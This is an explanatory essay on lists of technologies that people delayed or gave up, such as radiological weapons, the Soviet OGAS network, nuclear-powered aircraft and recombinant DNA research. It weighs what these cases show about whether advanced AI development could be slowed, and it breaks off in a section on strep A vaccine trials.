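# Lists of technologies held back, compiled to test whether AI could be slowed

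## The question the lists were made to answer

Since 2022 a few researchers in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions might steer artificial intelligence, have compiled lists of technologies that people could have pursued but delayed, limited or dropped. The lists include nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified crops, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and several kinds of weapon. The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could slow or halt advanced AI development, which many people in their field fear could end in catastrophe.

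A common assumption was that nobody could slow AI, because advanced AI could bring so much money and power that somebody would build it whatever anyone else decided. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, complained that people around her who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it. She parodied them as willing to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness" while thinking it deluded to try to coordinate a large number of people.

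### The claim that AI is inevitable

Technological inevitability is the view that people will build any feasible and useful technology, whatever anyone decides about it. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, set out the usual grounds for applying it to AI in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog. Military and economic competition gives states and companies strong incentives to develop powerful technologies even at some risk, and an actor that holds back lets someone less scrupulous develop them instead. Unilateral restraint therefore looks too disadvantageous, and a worldwide ban looks too hard because states would have to negotiate, monitor and enforce it for a fast-moving technology with both civilian and military uses. The founders of the AI company Mechanize defended a version of the inevitability view in a 2025 essay.

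In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a related but more precise view, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom reasoned that as instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected line of research that once needed a large programme will need only a tiny effort, or other research will reach the same capability indirectly. Short-term funding decisions would therefore affect only when a capability arrives.

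Bostrom named several ways the conjecture could fail. Research might effectively stop, in which case the conjecture predicts nothing. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve even with indefinitely long effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could, even though research in general continues, which would be permanent restraint. The EA Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* extends the claim to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That version is open to an objection Anders Sandberg raises in *Differential Technology Development*: the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there must be even fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg himself finds the objection uninteresting, since what matters is whether a civilization can get the significant capabilities it wants.

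The conjecture sets no dates, so a delay of fifty years is consistent with it, and Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it. No list of past cases could refute the conjecture, because a technology that nobody has built yet may still be built. But a list can show that people could have developed a technology for decades and did not, which may be enough for someone who wants more time to make AI safe. Sandberg is more pessimistic. He reviewed attempts to ban technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons and found that none was completely effective. If the conjecture is even roughly true, he expects somebody to develop deadly technologies sooner or later, once small, cheap and easily hidden workshops can produce them. He proposes influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before dangerous ones.

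A third form of the claim is that slowing down would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, laid it out in August 2022 in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, a post on why people worried about AI do so little to slow it. A campaign to shame AI companies into slowing down would do the most damage to those most capable of shame, which Alexander took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The lead would then pass to firms just behind them, such as Facebook, that care less about safety. If the US government regulated the whole industry instead, its rules would not bind China. Alexander described the choice as one between superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He admitted to making the numbers up, and allowed that a gap of thirty years between the careful and the careless developer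 might give safety research time for a revolution, so even in his account much depends on the length of the delay. He wrote that an agreement with China "sounds really hard", though he conceded the point to policy researchers who asked whether it was harder than making AI safe by technical means.

Readers thought the post argued against slowing AI. In March 2023, Alexander corrected them in *Open Thread 268*, writing "I'm not against it" and explaining that he had only been describing the state of the discussion. His post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* questioned whether AI is a race. He argued that if AI is an ordinary transformative technology, like electricity, whoever develops it first may not gain lasting dominance, just as Thomas Edison's heirs did not.

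Unlike the claim that technology in general is inevitable, the race argument is compatible with some technologies having been stopped. Alexander wrote that the European Union's ban on genetically modified organisms and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. He worries that stopping at home does little good while a rival carries on. Examples of restraint therefore do little to answer this worry unless all the capable rivals held back. Grace offers the genetic manipulation of humans as such an example. As far as she knows, countries barely pursue it, although it would make them more competitive, and they have no explicit agreement to abstain.

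### Joy's call for relinquishment

Bill Joy had argued for giving up whole lines of research twenty-two years before the first of the lists. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and then its chief scientist, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) in the magazine *Wired*. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, partly because their products might copy themselves, and partly because individuals or small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He rejected defensive shields as a solution. Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that nothing could stop it from attacking the biosphere itself. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", in which people would stop developing the technologies that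 were too dangerous and, to that end, stop seeking certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. By his account, the United States realised that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily duplicate them, so the country would be safer without them. He expected relinquishment to be harder for the new technologies, because commercial firms would pursue them widely and because inspection is harder the more a forbidden activity resembles a legitimate one. He thought the greatest risk was perhaps an arms race, since such races are very hard to end once they begin.

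Maas quoted Joy in 2022 and considered Joy's picture of the risks early and in some ways outdated, but he took up the underlying question of whether people could give up a powerful technology if safety required it. To answer it, he looked for many more precedents. His working longlist held about 160 candidate cases by the time he described it in a forum comment, and he had yet to investigate many of them.

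### Possible or frequent

A list like that can support two claims that are easy to run together: that restraint is possible, and that it is frequent.

One good example is enough to show that people can hold back a technology. If the opposing view is that people build every feasible and useful technology, a single clear exception disproves it. If a defender narrows the claim to technologies as valuable as advanced AI, the exception must be about as tempting as AI, but one strong example is still better evidence than many weak ones.

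The lists can't show how often people hold back technologies, because none of them gives the total number that people could have held back. If all 160 of Maas's candidates proved to be real cases of restraint and came from a pool of 200 tempting technologies, restraint would be the normal outcome. If the pool were 20,000, they would make up less than one per cent of it.

The compilers nevertheless make claims about frequency. Grace calls it "commonplace" for people to intentionally slow a technology out of caution, based on about ten examples. Maas argues that a count of known cases is probably too low, because people remember terrible new weapons and failures of arms control better than weapons that nobody built, and because some decisions to drop a technology left no public record. These are fair reasons to distrust a low count, but they don't show how many cases are missing.

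AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* had the narrower aim of finding out under what circumstances concern about harm to others can overcome large incentives to pursue a technology. Answering that requires both cases of restraint and cases in which people had the same concern but pursued the technology anyway.

### Restraint, delay and abandonment

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop, or at least not to deploy, a technology that the actor could have pursued. Maas's definition adds that the actor withholds it indefinitely. Delay is broader and includes any technology that arrives later than it could have, whether or not anyone chose that. In one of Maas's examples, people had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed such an easy improvement. Abandonment means ending work after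 development has begun. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in the early 1990s with a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

The lists include cases of all three kinds, and many have little to do with caution. The entries that bear on slowing AI are those that pass four tests, drawn from the compilers' own conditions: the technology was feasible, someone had a strong incentive to pursue it, people held it back, and they did so out of concern about harm.

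Feasibility comes first because it is what a sceptic will usually dispute. The sceptic argues that the technology never stood a chance, that the people in charge knew this, and that they would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas calls this explanation "scientific unviability" and accepts something close to it for some of his cases, in which those who cancelled a project thought, rightly or wrongly, that it would not work or would cost too much. Weather warfare, for example, is prohibited by a 1977 treaty, but Sandberg notes that the cloud seeding tried during the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, and that militarily useful weather control remains unrealized. States that signed the treaty may therefore have given up very little.

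The incentive test rules out worthless technologies. Grace's example is a machine that sprays excrement into its user's eyes. Probably nobody has ever built one, but that isn't evidence of restraint. She argues that an AI system likely to destroy the world, including its makers, is at least as useless to them, so nobody has a deep economic incentive to build it. But makers act on the incentives they perceive, so this holds only if they believe the danger. Compilers can also disagree about how strong an incentive was. Grace counts human cloning among her valuable technologies, but it fails the test if Sandberg is right that the bans on it have succeeded simply because demand is very low.

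It also matters how much of a technology's benefit goes to the actor who decides whether to pursue it, a share called value capture. Grace points out that the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. A vaccine would have been worth a great deal to patients and perhaps to a manufacturer, but a regulator does not collect the proceeds, so its refusal is weak evidence about what a company would do if it could make a large profit.

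Judging whether people held a technology back means comparing what happened with what would have happened if they had pressed ahead, which nobody can observe. Grace requires research or uptake to be drastically slower than it could have been. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, AI Impacts' summary of its first case studies, sets a much lower bar by also counting actors who "showed hesitation or caution". A law against a technology doesn't prove that it was held back. Grace lists the development of recreational drugs, but Sandberg observes that production and use of banned drugs remain widespread after decades of enforcement, and that the drastic reduction was in scientific research on them.

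For Grace, the motive for holding a technology back must be concern about safety or ethics. This test excludes cases like margarine, which Canada prohibited from 1886 to 1949 even though it was feasible and profitable, because Sandberg attributes the ban largely to lobbying by the dairy industry. AI Impacts is stricter, and uses "resisted technological temptation" only for valuable technologies that an actor passed up because of downsides that would not fall directly on that actor. Even Joy's favourite precedent is doubtful by this standard, since on his account the Americans gave up biological weapons for their own security. AI Impacts' list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has a separate heading for other failures to pursue a tempting technology, among them the "AI winters", periods when interest in AI and money for it collapsed.

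The reason people held a technology back doesn't matter when testing whether valuable technologies are inevitably developed. Even one that people simply neglected shows that economic incentives are not always enough, and Grace uses penicillin as an example. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The reason does matter to someone who hopes to slow AI on purpose by persuading people that it is dangerous.

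The lists that began the exercise appeared within fifteen months of one another.

| Date | Compiler | List | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Maas | *Paths Untaken*, with a longlist behind it | About 160 candidate cases in the longlist |
| December 2022 | Grace | Valuable technologies slowed over safety or ethics | About ten entries, some covering whole fields |
| April 2023 | AI Impacts: case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, summary by Korzekwa | First results of the technological temptations project | Three case studies |
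| October 2023 (last edit) | AI Impacts | *Incentivized technologies not pursued* | Three investigated cases and 11 plausible ones, plus three under other motives |

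## Matthijs Maas's survey of about 160 candidate cases

Maas published *Paths Untaken* on 9 August 2022 as part of Verfassungsblog's debate on law and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. He wanted legal scholars to study when people might need to hold a technology back, whether they could, and how law might help. The essay names about twenty technologies or groups of technologies, most of them in a single clause, and links to an online database for the rest.

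Maas, posting on a forum as MMMaas, described the database as a survey of restraint that actors chose alone, agreed on with others or had imposed on them from outside. He gave each entry ratings, which he called subjective, for how strong the restraint was and how well the case would transfer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A case can rate high on one and low on the other, for instance if a government suppressed a technology completely but for reasons with no counterpart in AI.

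At one point Maas expected to turn the work into a paper or post within about a month, but in June 2023 the page for a podcast interview with him, *Can we pause AI Development?* (2023), still linked to an "incomplete longlist". The figure of 160 is therefore best read as a count of cases to investigate. His later book for Oxford University Press, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, takes up the broader theme that the course of AI is "not preordained".

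### Delays and their six causes

Maas sorts his examples into two groups. The first contains technologies that arrived decades or centuries later than they could have, and he gives six causes for the delays.

| Cause of delay | Maas's example | Did anyone decide to hold the technology back? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | The flying shuttle in weaving | No |
| Inventors and investors were unsure whether the technology was legal | Mechanised sawmills in England | No, they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them |
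| Local culture favoured something else | Electric cars in the United States | No, buyers came to prefer petrol cars |
| A government imposed a policy from above | The Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year ban on firearms in Japan | Yes |
| Officials fought among themselves | India's nuclear weapons and the early Soviet force of intercontinental missiles | Not as a policy |
| Earlier choices had drawn money and attention elsewhere | Neural networks, the basis of most current AI | No |

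Only the Japanese example is clearly technological restraint. The others are unintended delays, so they are evidence against technological inevitability but offer little to anyone who hopes to slow a technology on purpose.

Some of the delays also made little difference in the end. Infighting slowed India's nuclear program and the Soviet Union's missile program, but it didn't change what either country wanted. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and declared itself a nuclear power in 1998. The Soviet Union was slow to build a large force of intercontinental missiles, but it flew one in August 1957, before the United States had done so successfully.

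The sawmill example is more useful to Maas's legal readers. He says investors stayed away from mechanised sawmills for centuries because of a law that did not exist. If he is right, doubt about the law can deter investment even without a ban. But the investors were avoiding a risk to themselves, and nobody had to persuade them to give up a profit for the sake of others.

The last cause is what the AI researcher Sara Hooker calls a "hardware lottery". An approach to computing can succeed because it suits the machines that happen to exist, while a better idea goes unused until suitable hardware is available. Maas suggests that early investment in symbolic AI, which programmed computers with explicit rules, may have delayed neural networks by decades. Writing as MMMaas, he was more tentative, saying he had only recently begun to read about the idea. He thought the lock-in hadn't really been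 permanent, and expected specialised hardware to hinder academic researchers more than private laboratories, which can better afford to try something else.

### Technologies that people dropped

Maas's second group contains technologies that people imagined but deliberately did not pursue, or started and then abandoned. Most are weapons. He writes that worries about risk and treaty commitments led the United States to forgo a range of unusual nuclear delivery systems, cruise missiles powered by nuclear ramjets, and space-based missile defences such as Project Excalibur. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, never got past the design stage. Maas also includes the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, several biological weapons programmes that governments slowed or that never became very effective, radiological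 weapons, and most attempts to build a nuclear bomb.

The civilian and mixed entries include OGAS, a planned Soviet computer network, and French hovertrains, which Maas says fell victim to conflicts of interest within the state elite. He also lists nuclear-powered aircraft and DARPA's programme to build thinking machines. DARPA moved that programme's money to applied computing, such as simulations of nuclear explosions. Maas also includes Project Westford, an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to form a layer that would reflect radio signals.

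Some technologies in this group were built before they were abandoned. The United States put the Westford needles into orbit, and communications satellites soon made them unnecessary. Abandonment also isn't always permanent. The Americans gave up their nuclear ramjet missile in 1964, but in 2018 Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile of its own, the Burevestnik. Maas counts only indefinite withholding as restraint, so a later revival can disqualify a case that had seemed to qualify for fifty years.

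The essay has little room for evidence on any single entry. Three entries (radiological weapons, OGAS and nuclear-powered aircraft) have histories detailed enough to show who stopped the work and why.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Maas writes that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned such weapons, which the American press of the 1940s called "death dust". Meyer, Bidgood and Potter compared the American and Soviet programmes in *Death Dust*, a 2020 article in the journal *International Security*. In a later book with the same main title, Potter, Bidgood and colleagues added Britain, Iraq and, on weaker evidence, Egypt.

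In May 1941 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein published a story about radioactive dust as a weapon. The same month, an American government committee on uranium listed three military uses of atomic fission. The first was scattering radioactive material over enemy territory from aircraft, and another was explosive bombs. Potter and colleagues write that some defence officials who became interested in radiological weapons considered them horrific but inevitable. At least three states tested such weapons, including Iraq, which tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s, but there is no evidence that any state deployed one.

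States took the weapon seriously and some people thought it was bound to come, but no country ever added it to its arsenal. That history fits Maas's argument very well, though the reasons countries didn't adopt the weapon support his argument less.

No single leader seems to have cancelled the programmes. In *The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons* (2021), a podcast from the journal International Security, Sarah Bidgood said that both ended gradually as interest and funding fell, the American one in about 1954 and the Soviet one in about 1958. The article's three co-authors told Kaplan in the interview *Death Dust* that this happened because the weapons were hard to produce and maintain, they came to look less useful than nuclear and chemical weapons, and neither government felt much threatened by the other's programme.

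The Americans faced serious technical problems. They had chosen tantalum-182, a radioactive metal that loses half its activity in about four months, so any stockpile would have needed constant replacement. They had no dedicated plant for making it, and they gave priority to plutonium for nuclear bombs. Bidgood explained that radiological weapons could look like a poor man's nuclear weapon, but both countries lost interest once they had strong nuclear forces.

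Personalities and intelligence mattered too. The Soviet programme faded after its senior advocates died or retired, and the American programme never had supporters of that rank. As far as the surviving records show, American officials did not know that the Soviet Union was working on the same weapon, which may partly explain why the two countries avoided a race. Bidgood wondered whether those officials would have valued the weapon more if they had known. Soviet intelligence had a good picture of the American work, and the Soviet programme ended after the American one did.

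A treaty didn't end the programmes either. The two countries negotiated their draft convention in the late 1970s, about twenty years after both programmes had stopped. This differs from Maas's account, in which they abandoned the weapons even after an attempt at a ban had failed. The draft failed to win enough support, partly because negotiators could not agree on what counted as a radiological weapon.

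Poor performance and a better alternative therefore explain this case more fully than caution does. The two governments gave up one weapon of mass destruction while building large numbers of a more powerful one. The case is good evidence that people can be wrong when they expect a weapon to be inevitable, but it offers little support for the idea that governments will give up a military advantage for fear of the harm, since these two saw little advantage to give up.

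It is also unclear whether the case has ended. Kaplan's interviewees worried that Russia had renewed its interest in weapons designed to maximise contamination. Bidgood's example was Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that many analysts believe may carry a warhead encased in cobalt to increase the fallout. She noted that Poseidon is not quite a radiological weapon, because it relies on a nuclear explosion.

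### The Soviet computer network OGAS

Maas calls OGAS an early "internet" and writes that a Soviet committee stopped it. The name is a Russian abbreviation for a national automated system for processing information and managing the economy. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, developed the plan from the early 1960s. He wanted to connect factories and offices across the country to regional computing centres, and to connect those centres to one in Moscow, so that planners could run the economy with up-to-date information.

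The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, made the main decision on 1 October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the proposal. Money was a real objection, since Glushkov had told the leadership that the network would cost more than the Soviet space and nuclear programmes together. The Politburo declined to fund the full national network and supported a much smaller effort to introduce computers in separate ministries and enterprises. Glushkov kept promoting the larger plan until he died in 1982. The phrase "pulled the plug" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that officials shut down a running network when they had only refused to fund a proposed one.

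In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters attributes the failure largely to rivalry between Soviet institutions. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration both wanted control of the project, and ministries and factory managers had reasons to protect their own information. This agrees with Maas's general remark that infighting was behind some of his cases.

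Cost and bureaucratic self-interest explain well why OGAS was held back, without assuming that the Politburo worried about harm to others. It is also unclear how tempting the technology was. A network to manage a planned economy would have been worth much less than the internet turned out to be, and it might never have worked at the scale Glushkov intended.

The decision did not stop computer networks elsewhere. The American ARPANET, from which the internet grew, had connected its first computers in 1969. A commenter on Maas's essay noted that many of his other examples also concern only one or two countries, so they do not address the worry about rivals. The commenter suggested studying single technologies at the international level to find out whether restraint had delayed them everywhere.

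### Nuclear-powered aircraft

The nuclear-powered aircraft is a stronger case by that test, because both superpowers tried to develop one and neither put one into service. The American military began work in 1946. A reactor needs very little fuel, so a nuclear bomber could in theory have stayed in the air for days and reached any target without refuelling. Between 1955 and 1957 the US Air Force repeatedly flew a modified B-36 bomber with a working reactor on board, although ordinary engines powered it. The Soviet Union made similar test flights in the early 1960s.

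President John F. Kennedy ended the American nuclear-powered aircraft programme in March 1961, in a message to Congress on the defence budget. He said the effort had taken nearly fifteen years and about a billion dollars, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. By then the United States had long-range missiles and bombers that could refuel in flight, which could do the same job.

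Maas says that nuclear aircraft "fell prey to risk concerns and costs". Kennedy cited cost and performance when he cancelled the project. Risk also mattered, in large part because it made the aircraft harder to engineer. A reactor in an aircraft exposes the crew to radiation, and the shielding needed to protect them is so heavy that it was hard to design an aircraft that flew well enough to be useful. A crash could also have scattered radioactive material over a wide area. A government less concerned about its pilots and the people below might have accepted a lighter shield and gone further, so caution probably raised the cost of the project. But Kennedy had enough reason to cancel it even without considering the danger to people on the ground.

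Of the three cases, this one comes closest to the sceptic's account. But the Americans spent fifteen years and a billion dollars reaching their verdict, which suggests that the outcome wasn't obvious when they began.

### The count of abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

The essay's strongest figure is Maas's estimate that governments abandoned most of the "~31-38 nuclear weapons programs undertaken or considered". Nuclear weapons are clearly feasible and valuable to states, so the objections to death dust and nuclear aircraft don't apply to these cases.

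The figures support his claim. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. If these ten are the only states to have built the bomb, between 21 and 28 of the programmes, or roughly seven in ten, stopped short of one. Adding South Africa brings the number of abandoned programmes to between 22 and 29.

The result depends heavily on how "considered" is defined. Scholars of nuclear proliferation commonly distinguish states that explored the option, states that made a determined effort to get a bomb, and states that succeeded. Exploring can mean little more than a few studies and a discussion among ministers. Suppose, to use an invented number, that 15 of the 31 programmes never got past that stage. Then only 16 states made a serious attempt, and ten of them, a majority, built a bomb. A loose definition of a programme can therefore account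 for most of the abandoned programmes.

Maas also refers in the summary to "dozens of voluntarily cancelled" programmes, which is harder to defend. War and the United Nations inspections that followed ended Iraq's programme. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under strong American pressure. Several other states that considered the bomb had an ally that promised to defend them with its nuclear weapons, which made a national arsenal less valuable to them. All these states still went without a weapon they might have built, and Maas means to include outside pressure as a form of restraint. But that pressure required a powerful state with both a reason and the means to apply it.

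The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, was only part of the explanation. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear states' promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that the treaty lacked effective verification and that several states with active weapons programmes stayed out, including Argentina. Argentina nevertheless gave up its programme and joined the treaty in 1995, after its relations with Brazil, its regional rival, improved. This case is closer to what an advocate of slowing AI would hope for, because two competitors stopped together, but it involved far fewer actors than the full count suggests.

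Even on a strict count, many governments that could probably have built a nuclear weapon did not. This remains Maas's best evidence that competition does not force every capable state to acquire a powerful technology. It does not show that such a technology can be kept from everyone, since the most powerful states have nuclear weapons.

### The objection that the technologies did not work

Another reader of the essay liked the examples but asked how many reflected technical, economic or military limits. The reader was especially suspicious of the electric car example. Maas says that electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and then declined because people came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. The reader found this explanation very implausible and thought weak batteries were the more likely reason, citing a graph showing that lithium-ion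 batteries improved from about 80 watt-hours per kilogram in the early 1990s to around 300.

A third commenter replied that the two kinds of cause are hard to separate. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys and did not need hand-cranking, so a technical difference had produced a cultural one. The commenter added that if buyers had cared more about pollution, manufacturers might have invested in electric cars earlier and made them more competitive. The first reader wasn't persuaded, and asked for an estimate of how many sales the cars could have lost because of their image.

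The graph is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers a type of battery that did not exist in the 1900s. Still, it is well established that early electric cars had a short range, so a buyer who wanted to tour the countryside had a practical reason to choose petrol. Maas would need evidence that buyers rejected electric cars that could have served them equally well. The third commenter makes a better point, that a technology that loses its market early also loses the money that would have improved it. That would mean the electric car was delayed by neglect rather than by a decision to hold it back.

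Maas had anticipated the general objection in the essay. He argues that when a state declines to pursue an important technology because of risk, cost or moral concern, later observers often mistake the decision for a judgment that the technology was unviable. He accepts that some of the technologies were unviable. In other cases, he thinks another technology had made the new one redundant, or the decision resulted from political instability, infighting or diplomatic bargaining. He finds genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases".

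This warning is fair, but it doesn't show whether observers have misread any particular decision. That requires finding out what the decision-makers believed at the time. Bidgood and her colleagues did this for radiological weapons, using American records that the Clinton administration declassified in the 1990s, and found that technical difficulty and low military value were important. Kennedy gave similar reasons for cancelling the nuclear aircraft. The sceptic's reading is mostly right in these two cases, while OGAS is a case of infighting.

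Maas also claims that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is "better than would be expected from the perspective of rational interests". If so, actors must often have held back when going ahead would have served their interests. The United States and the Soviet Union lost little by giving up death dust, since they had thermonuclear bombs, and the United States probably gained by no longer paying for a nuclear-powered bomber. A rational-interest account would predict both decisions. The states that gave up nuclear weapons programmes fit Maas's claim better, but only where an ally's protection or a threat of punishment had not already changed their interests.

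Maas has a different use for the cases in which caution played little part. If something other than scientific failure can stop a technology, law and policy might be able to intervene at more points. He suggests that lawyers could influence how policymakers perceive AI, change the incentives of rival institutions, or redirect investment in hardware. OGAS partly supports this, because a dispute over budgets and control held up a large project for years. It is unclear whether anyone could produce such a dispute on purpose, and in every country that matters.

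### What Maas claims about AI

Maas did not offer the survey as a case for stopping AI, and wrote in the essay that restraint "may not be desirable" and that the history does not supply a blueprint for a reliable policy. The abstract of a talk he gave in April 2023, Chalmers' *Pausing AI?* (2023), repeats that past restraint does not make restraint on AI desirable now, or an easy, wise or competitive strategy. The subject had become much more prominent by then because an open letter published the month before had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

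Maas had reasons to be unsure whether restraint would be good. Many longtermists want humanity to build advanced AI eventually, if it is safe. They expect it to bring great scientific and economic benefits and perhaps to help people survive other catastrophes, and some think AI systems could matter morally. But he thought even a longtermist might favour permanently giving up some forms of AI if making them safe turned out to be astronomically unlikely. He was also cautious about whether restraint would work, because several conditions that had helped in earlier cases seemed weak or absent for AI.

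Maas concluded that people should be less pessimistic about restraint and keep it as a backup strategy in case it proves necessary. Supporting that conclusion takes much less evidence from the longlist than predicting that AI can be stopped. A few sound cases are enough to justify further study, even if most of the 160 turn out to be machines that didn't work or projects that ran out of money.

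## Katja Grace's list of valuable technologies held back

Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December 2022, four months after Maas's essay. In most of her essay, she answers, one by one, the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI. Her list of technologies takes up about a page, in a passage headed "Restraint is not radical", where she disputes the idea that slowing a technology would be both extreme and futile. She was unsure whether anyone should try to slow AI soon and tentatively guessed yes, but her main point was that people should at least think about it.

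Grace's list covers technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, and whose research or uptake appears drastically slower because of concerns about safety or ethics. Maas accepted almost any reason for holding a technology back but counted only technologies withheld indefinitely.

### Technologies nobody wants

Before listing valuable technologies, Grace compares an AI that would probably destroy its makers to machines too worthless to build, such as one that spreads caviar on roads. If people understood what such an AI would do, they wouldn't need a treaty to prevent it, just as they eat almost no sand without any agreement against it.

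Grace uses a two-player game to explore how dangerous AI would have to be for this to hold. A player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. If building carries no further risk, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case both lose ten units. If that chance is 50 per cent, a player who builds alone expects to lose one unit and would do better to abstain. But if the other player builds, abstaining loses ten units while building loses only six on average, so each player should copy the other.

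Under her payoffs, the better choice depends on *p*, the chance of destruction. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 45 per cent. Against an opponent who builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and abstaining −10, so building is better when *p* is below 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, building is a mistake whatever the opponent does, as with the caviar machine. Grace made up the numbers, and she notes that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. A larger loss would lower the first threshold but not change the second, because a player who abstains dies anyway if the opponent's machine goes wrong.

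The comparison with worthless machines therefore works only for people who think disaster is nearly certain. Grace concedes that few people are that pessimistic, and that developers might be wrong about the danger or expect the harm to come late. Her list of valuable technologies is meant for those cases, in which developers have a real or apparent incentive to build.

### The nine entries

Grace names nine technologies or fields but gives few places or dates. The last column fills in some of the better-known ones.

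| Grace's entry | What people held back | Where, and by whom |
|---|---|---|
| Medical research | Vaccines against strep A and Covid-19, among much else | Drug regulators, especially the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Nuclear energy | New power stations | Governments, regulators and voters in several rich countries |
| Fracking, which breaks rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil or gas | Drilling | France banned it in 2011, New York State announced a ban in 2014, and England began a moratorium in 2019 |
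| Genetics | Genetically modified food, gene drives (which spread an altered gene through a wild population) and early recombinant DNA experiments | The European Union for food, and researchers themselves for the DNA experiments |
| Weapons | Nuclear, biological and "maybe" chemical weapons | States, partly through treaties |
| Human reproduction | Cloning and genetic manipulation of people | Governments, funders and scientists in most countries |
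| Recreational drugs | Development of new drugs | Governments almost everywhere |
| Geoengineering | Research and field tests | Scientists, funders and local opponents |
| Science about humans | Surveys and other harmless studies | University ethics boards and EU data-protection law |

The tenth entry on Grace's list covers fields that respectable scientists find distasteful or embarrassing. She thinks stigma has clearly slowed research into intelligence, but is less sure how much economic value the world lost as a result.

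Grace's evidence for the ninth entry is her experience with a survey she had recently run. She estimated that European data rules and ethics approval accounted for perhaps more than half of the effort, though she says she may have misunderstood the rules. Even if she understood them perfectly, the extra work made the survey harder to run but didn't stop it, so this is a much weaker restriction than the ban on human cloning three entries earlier.

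Fracking meets the criterion only in some places. France kept its gas in the ground, while American companies drilled so widely that the United States became the world's largest gas producer. The French example shows that a government can give up something valuable out of caution, but it doesn't address the worry that a rival will carry on.

Grace herself has doubts about the weapons, adding in brackets that maybe they "just aren't useful". It is also hard to tell from a treaty whether a state has held back. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history.

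The recombinant DNA case is better documented. By the early 1970s, researchers had learned to join genetic material from different organisms. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace said some of them were alarmed by a proposed experiment to put cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and spreads between people. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. Scientists complied, although many disagreed, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California set the terms for resuming the work. The participants sorted experiments by risk, set precautions for each class and ruled out the most dangerous ones.

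One of the podcast hosts asked whether people had ever slowed a technology that was really dangerous, as opposed to being overcautious. Grace offered Asilomar but said she didn't know how dangerous the experiments had been. She also suggested that research is easier to slow before particular people stand to make "piles of money" from it the following year. Asilomar fits that pattern, since Genentech, the first well-known company built on recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976. The moratorium lasted about seven months.

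### Strep A vaccines

Grace's most specific example is a ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which she attributes to the FDA. Group A streptococcus, or strep A, is a bacterium that causes sore throats, skin infections and sometimes fatal invasive disease. Infection can also set off rheumatic fever, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue and may permanently damage the heart.

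Some vaccine researchers agree with her about the ban. *An Experimental Group A Streptococcus Vaccine That Reduces Pharyngitis and Tonsillitis* refers to a 25-year FDA ban on vaccine research in human subjects, but the regulation was about something else.

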